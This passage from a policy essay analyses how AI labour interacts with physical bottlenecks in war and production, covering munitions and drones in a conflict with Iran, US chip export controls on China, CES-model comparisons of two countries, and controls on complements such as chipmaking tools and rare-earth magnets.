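Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing scarce munitions with cheap ones. Its soldiers steer small first-person-view drones using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's defense ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, but AI guidance can then keep the drone on course. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 CSIS report that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.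 Ukrainian forces could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, so the same stock would hit at least four times as many targets.

This is a large gain from AI, but it does not require a large deployed AI workforce. The guidance software runs on a small chip in each drone, so a country with few data centers can use it. More AI workers might help engineers improve the software, but once it works, copying it to another drone costs almost nothing.

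Small drones cannot replace most of the missiles used against Iran, because they fly only about 20 miles. The United States has copied Iran's longer-range Shahed-136 drone. The copy, LUCAS, costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles, but its warhead weighs only 40 pounds. According to CSIS, American forces used some in the war but did not have enough to match Iran's attacks. Production was therefore a tighter limit than design. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026).

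### Whether better targeting can save missiles

AI labor may add little once launchers and munitions run short. This argument is most convincing for missile defense, because another thousand AI analysts cannot replace an interceptor once a ballistic missile is in flight.

However, they might prevent the launch. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, about 125 a day, and launches were down 90% after a week. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, a 90% drop saves about 225 interceptors a day. American strikes on launchers probably caused part of the drop, but Iran may also have been saving its missiles. Public records do not show how much each contributed, or how many launchers Maven found that human analysts would have missed.

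Faster assessment can save munitions too. Suppose a missile destroys its target 80% of the time. Firing two at once succeeds 96% of the time. Firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss succeeds just as often, but uses an average of 1.2 missiles, or 40% fewer. Waiting to check works for a bridge, which will still be there in an hour, but often not for an incoming missile or a launcher that can drive away. It also requires a sensor that can observe the target again.

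The supply of munitions does not limit cyber operations. The newest models can break into well-protected test networks, although a defender may repair the flaw they used afterwards. The campaign against Iran included cyber forces, but secrecy makes their contribution hard to judge. In logistics, AI workers could help load and route the 30 to 40 American transport flights that reached the region each day at the busiest times, but raising that number much would require more aircraft and crews.

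Weapons design could matter more over several years, but scarce parts and factory space would still limit production of a better Patriot. AI engineers would probably contribute more by designing weapons that ordinary factories can make in large numbers, as Ukraine's drone makers have done. AI labor therefore looks least useful in a war that lasts weeks and depends on existing stocks, and more useful in one long enough for factories to change what they build.

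The war with Iran is also a poor guide to a contest between two countries with large AI workforces. American aircraft were soon able to fly over much of Iran and drop cheap bombs, whereas China's air defenses would take much longer to destroy. The number of targets struck is not a good measure of success either. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets before the April 7 ceasefire, but negotiations had stalled by the end of June, and a new round of fighting began in July.

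## Policy analysis: what bottlenecks mean for export controls

American export controls limit China's computing power but not most of its other inputs. If extra AI workers are worth most to a country that has few of them and plenty of factories, the controls could hurt China a great deal. But those factories could make up for some of the missing AI workers.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell chips, but only under license. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers. Nvidia also had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

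China restricts this trade too, by admitting the chips case by case. The United States allows ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but they must keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Together, the two allowances equal about a fifth of the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in its latest quarter but has for now stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

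Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but a rule that took effect on November 19 makes this harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

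The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them. That many could run only about a thousand coding agents in the Artificial Analysis test described earlier. The newest chips could run perhaps ten times as many agents within the same limit. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license. Because the rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, it doesn't seem to cover chips that Chinese companies rent in Virginia.

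The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers based in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Controls on chipmaking are older. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added some chipmaking equipment to its list of export-controlled items, along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

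Congress may soon go further. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott has backed adding three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
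- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House and would extend export control law to cloud computing, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

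### Two countries with opposite strengths

Suppose country A has ten times as many AI workers as country B, but B has twice as much of everything those workers need. The CES formula from the production models, with an s of one-third, gives each country's output. A country with one unit of each input would produce 1.

| σ | Ten times the AI workers | Twice the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.39 |
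| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 1.63 |

At a σ of 0.5, the first country produces 1/(0.333/10 + 0.667) = 1.43 and the second 1/(0.333 + 0.667/2) = 1.50. The first country overtakes the second as σ rises past a value between 0.55 and 0.6, which is in the middle of the published estimates for capital and labor. The evidence on σ is therefore too uncertain to be sure which country would come out ahead.

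These numbers illustrate the importance of σ and are not a forecast. China's twofold lead in every other input is a simplification. Its actual lead is larger in robots and smaller in total factory output, and the United States has more of some complements, such as experienced software companies. The earlier example with more realistic ratios put the United States 5% ahead at a σ of 0.5. Output also differs from power, because a country could produce less in total and still have more ships or better ones.

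### Denying chips and adding chips

Now suppose the two countries have equal amounts of everything except AI workers, and σ is still 0.5. Halving the smaller AI workforce cuts that country's output from 1 to 0.75, a loss of 25%. Doubling the larger workforce raises that country's output from 1.43 to 1.46, a gain of about 2.4%, and requires adding 20 AI workers for each one the smaller country lost.

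Bottlenecks therefore weaken the case for an ever larger American lead more than they weaken the case for keeping chips from China. Without strong bottlenecks, this difference disappears. At a σ of 1, halving the smaller workforce cuts output by 21% and doubling the larger one raises output by 26%, and both changes widen the ratio between the two countries' outputs by the same amount.

The 25% loss assumes that AI copies already do all cognitive work. The loss is smaller while people still do much of that work. The next table uses the same σ of 0.5 and the same tenfold gap in copies, but adds equal human workforces that can do the same tasks.

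| Cognitive work that the smaller country's copies do | Halving its copies | Doubling the larger country's copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% as much as its people | −0.2% | +2.7% |
| 10% as much | −1.5% | +7.1% |
| 40% as much | −4.2% | +4.2% |
| As much as its people | −6.3% | +2.1% |
| All of it | −25% | +2.4% |

Early on, doubling the larger workforce changes output more than halving the smaller one, because it involves many more copies. Halving the smaller workforce has the larger effect once that country's copies do about 40% as much cognitive work as its people. Both countries are probably near the top of the table today, since spending on AI suggests that American copies do at most about a tenth as much cognitive work as Americans do. The controls therefore reduce Chinese output only slightly at present, and most of their effect would come later.

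An H200 that export controls keep China from buying in 2026 would be badly out of date by the time AI copies did half of China's cognitive work. To have a large effect, the controls would therefore have to stay tight for years and also limit the chips China makes itself.

Export controls would also have to withstand more smuggling. In the last row, one more copy is worth 49 times as much in the smaller country as in the larger one. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but a gap anywhere near that size could make smuggling profitable even after heavy spending on forged paperwork. The Chip Security Act tries to address this by making chips traceable. According to Faisal, Nvidia has announced that some cloud companies outside the United States will have to install software that tracks their processors.

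### What the two countries are competing for

Heim and Feith treat the lead in compute as the main thing at stake. The calculations partly support this view. A country with few AI copies has good reason to want more, and its rival has reason to withhold them, but the calculations don't show that going from ten times the workforce to twenty times would achieve much.

A second view is that the winner will be the country whose companies, factories and hospitals make the best use of AI. The company data fit this view well, since software firms that adopted agents wrote far more code but finished only slightly more work. If it is right, a government should care more about how quickly a clinic or machine shop can reorganize than about who owns the most chips. Defenders of this view can point to China's five-year plan, which directs AI research towards physical uses.

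The American Action Forum, a think tank in Washington, accepts that China has advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled people, but notes that compute is one of the few scarce inputs that other governments can restrict. That explains why the US government keeps returning to chips, though it doesn't show that chips matter most.

Some people would loosen the controls if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is not near. They argue that controls delay access to technology. The American Action Forum points out that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's access but did not prevent it. A five-year delay is very valuable if AI takes over most cognitive work during those years. If that takes 20 years instead, both countries will spend much of that time in the upper rows of the table, where losing the copies hurts China little.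 Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers would have a home market without American competition, and American companies would lose the sales.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made the commercial version of this argument in April and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, but China's behavior gives the argument some independent support. China rations imports of H200 chips, presumably to protect its own chip industry, whereas a government that valued extra copies above everything else would admit every H200 it could get.

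The argument for loosening export controls is stronger for chips than for the machines that make them. An H200 sold this year will be nearly worthless for running agents in six or seven years, so a mistaken sale would have little lasting effect. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, could still be making chips then. Someone who is unsure when superintelligence will arrive could therefore support selling older chips but not the machines.

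### Whether AI research or cyber operations could decide the rest

Defenders of the compute lead argue that physical limits are weaker in AI research and cyber operations than in manufacturing, so a country could win in those areas first and use its gains to overcome its other shortages.

In the two-country example, the country with ten times the AI workers was about 5% behind at a σ of 0.5. It could catch up if its AI researchers made its factories, laboratories and power plants only 5% more productive. A compute lead also keeps its value longer in AI research, because chips run the experiments as well as the AI workers.

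But this requires the lead in research to keep growing, and the better models to improve physical production before the rival obtains similar ones. The best rough estimate so far is that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to only about half of another doubling. Chinese developers had come close to American models by early 2025 with far less compute, and better methods spread when people publish them, change jobs or steal them. Chinese factories can also match American productivity gains once their engineers learn how.

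The reply is more convincing for cyber operations, but there the advantage comes mainly from the quality of the model. One OpenAI model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network for less than $200. At that price, a country with a tenth of the compute could afford to attack every target it could find, but it might not have a model capable of doing so. The US government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion in 2026, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of their cyber abilities. The American Action Forum treats this as a further extension of export controls.

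Having a much better model for a few months could still matter a great deal if a country used it to disable its rival's data centers or power grid. The size of the rival's factories would not protect it from such an attack. Export controls help create this gap in model quality only to the extent that they slow the training of Chinese models, which depends on a few large clusters rather than on the total number of AI workers.

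### Controls beyond chips

If complements limit what AI workers can do, Washington could try to restrict those too. How well this would work depends on who makes the complements.

| Input | Main suppliers | What China makes | What China could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Many tools, but not the most advanced lithography machines | Gallium, germanium, rare earths |
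| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Less advanced versions | The same materials |
| Robot parts | China, Japan, Germany | Most parts, but few of the most precise screws | Magnets, motors, batteries |
| Laboratory instruments | United States, Europe, Japan | Gene sequencers and many simpler instruments | Drug ingredients, laboratory animals |
| Power equipment | China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, United States | Nearly everything | Batteries, solar panels, transformer parts |

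The case for export controls is strongest for chipmaking tools. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in this industry, according to figures in the American Action Forum's article, and China still needs what they sell. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. But the American share is only 41%, so the controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan. The American Action Forum notes that American rules have usually been stricter than those of allies, which lets foreign companies take the sales that American companies lose.

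Limits on servicing may matter as much as limits on new sales. Chipmakers need spare parts and visiting engineers to keep their machines running, so limiting servicing would affect the chips China makes now, while limiting sales affects factories it has yet to equip. An earlier draft of the MATCH Act banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Congress has since softened the bill to allow servicing with American permission.

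Memory is a good target for export controls meant to limit the number of AI workers, because fast memory often limits how many copies of a model a chip can run. Only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. China's CXMT is trying to join them. If it succeeds, Huawei will be able to turn more of its processors into useful AI chips, regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell.

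Robot parts are a much worse target. Washington could ask Germany and Japan to stop selling precision ball screws to China, which might slow Chinese humanoid production for a few years. But humanoids are still a tiny share of China's robots, and China makes most other robot parts itself. It also makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American robot makers need for their motors.

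China has already used magnets this way. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries had to pause production lines because they lacked parts that make up a very small share of a car's cost. These parts were a weak link in car production, and the same shortage would stop a robot factory.

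The United States and its allies lead in the most advanced laboratory instruments, including electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. A ban on exporting them could slow Chinese biology and materials science, where experiments already take much longer than the thinking. But the slowest part of drug development is testing in patients, whom China can recruit at home, so export controls can't restrict their supply. The harm would also spread further than with most controls, because patients in other countries could benefit from drugs developed in China. American laboratories also depend on China, which was their main foreign supplier of research monkeys until it stopped exporting them in 2020. Researchers then had to delay studies and pay far more for each animal.

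Restricting exports of power equipment to China would achieve almost nothing, because China builds its own turbines, transformers and transmission lines. The United States is more vulnerable to such restrictions, since much of its new power capacity consists of batteries and China makes most of the world's battery cells.

### Which side a shortage hurts more

The two-country example also explains why Beijing might prefer to respond by restricting materials. A country in the American position is far more exposed to a shortage of physical inputs than to a shortage of chips. At a σ of 0.5, that country, with ten times the AI workers, loses 9.6% of its output if it loses a tenth of its other inputs, but only 0.5% if it loses a tenth of its AI workers. The country in the Chinese position, with twice the other inputs, loses 5.3% in either case.

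No embargo could remove a tenth of all physical inputs from an economy as large as America's. But a shortage of magnets or gallium can stop far more production than their share of costs would suggest until buyers find a replacement, and new mines and refineries take years to build. The risk of such a shortage has grown with each round of controls. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

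American planners could reduce this risk by building up stocks and paying for magnet factories outside China before adding controls on robot parts. If the controls came first, China could respond while the United States still had no alternative.

### Clearing bottlenecks at home

If σ is 0.5, the country that already has ten times the AI workers would do better to work on its own bottlenecks than to add more. Doubling its AI workforce would bring a 2.4% gain, the same as having 2.6% more of every other input. Even if its AI workers do only a tenth as much cognitive work as its people, doubling them is worth the same as about 4% more of every other input. If σ is 1 and AI workers do all cognitive work, other inputs would have to grow by 41% to match a doubling, so buying chips looks much more sensible.

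Some American bottlenecks are mostly rules, like those that held up the SunZia power line. Others are physical, such as the shortage of experienced reactor builders or the slow production of missiles. Legislators can ease the bottlenecks caused by rules without spending much, although people whose land a power line crosses will have reasons to object, and some approvals exist to prevent serious mistakes.

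Unlike export controls, clearing these bottlenecks needs no agreement from the Netherlands or Japan and gives China no new reason to withhold magnets, and smugglers can't undo it. It also makes existing chips more useful. If the country with ten times the AI workers doubled its other inputs, doubling its AI workforce afterwards would add 4.8% to output instead of 2.4%.

However, export controls take effect much faster. The November rule took effect three days after the government filed it, while a factory or power line takes years to build even with every permit in hand. Domestic reform also does nothing to slow a rival. Someone worried mainly about what the Chinese military could do with more AI workers would still want to restrict chips and chipmaking tools, even if every US power line had its permits. Someone who mainly wants the American economy to stay ahead has less reason to restrict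 them and should worry more about the projects waiting to connect to the grid.
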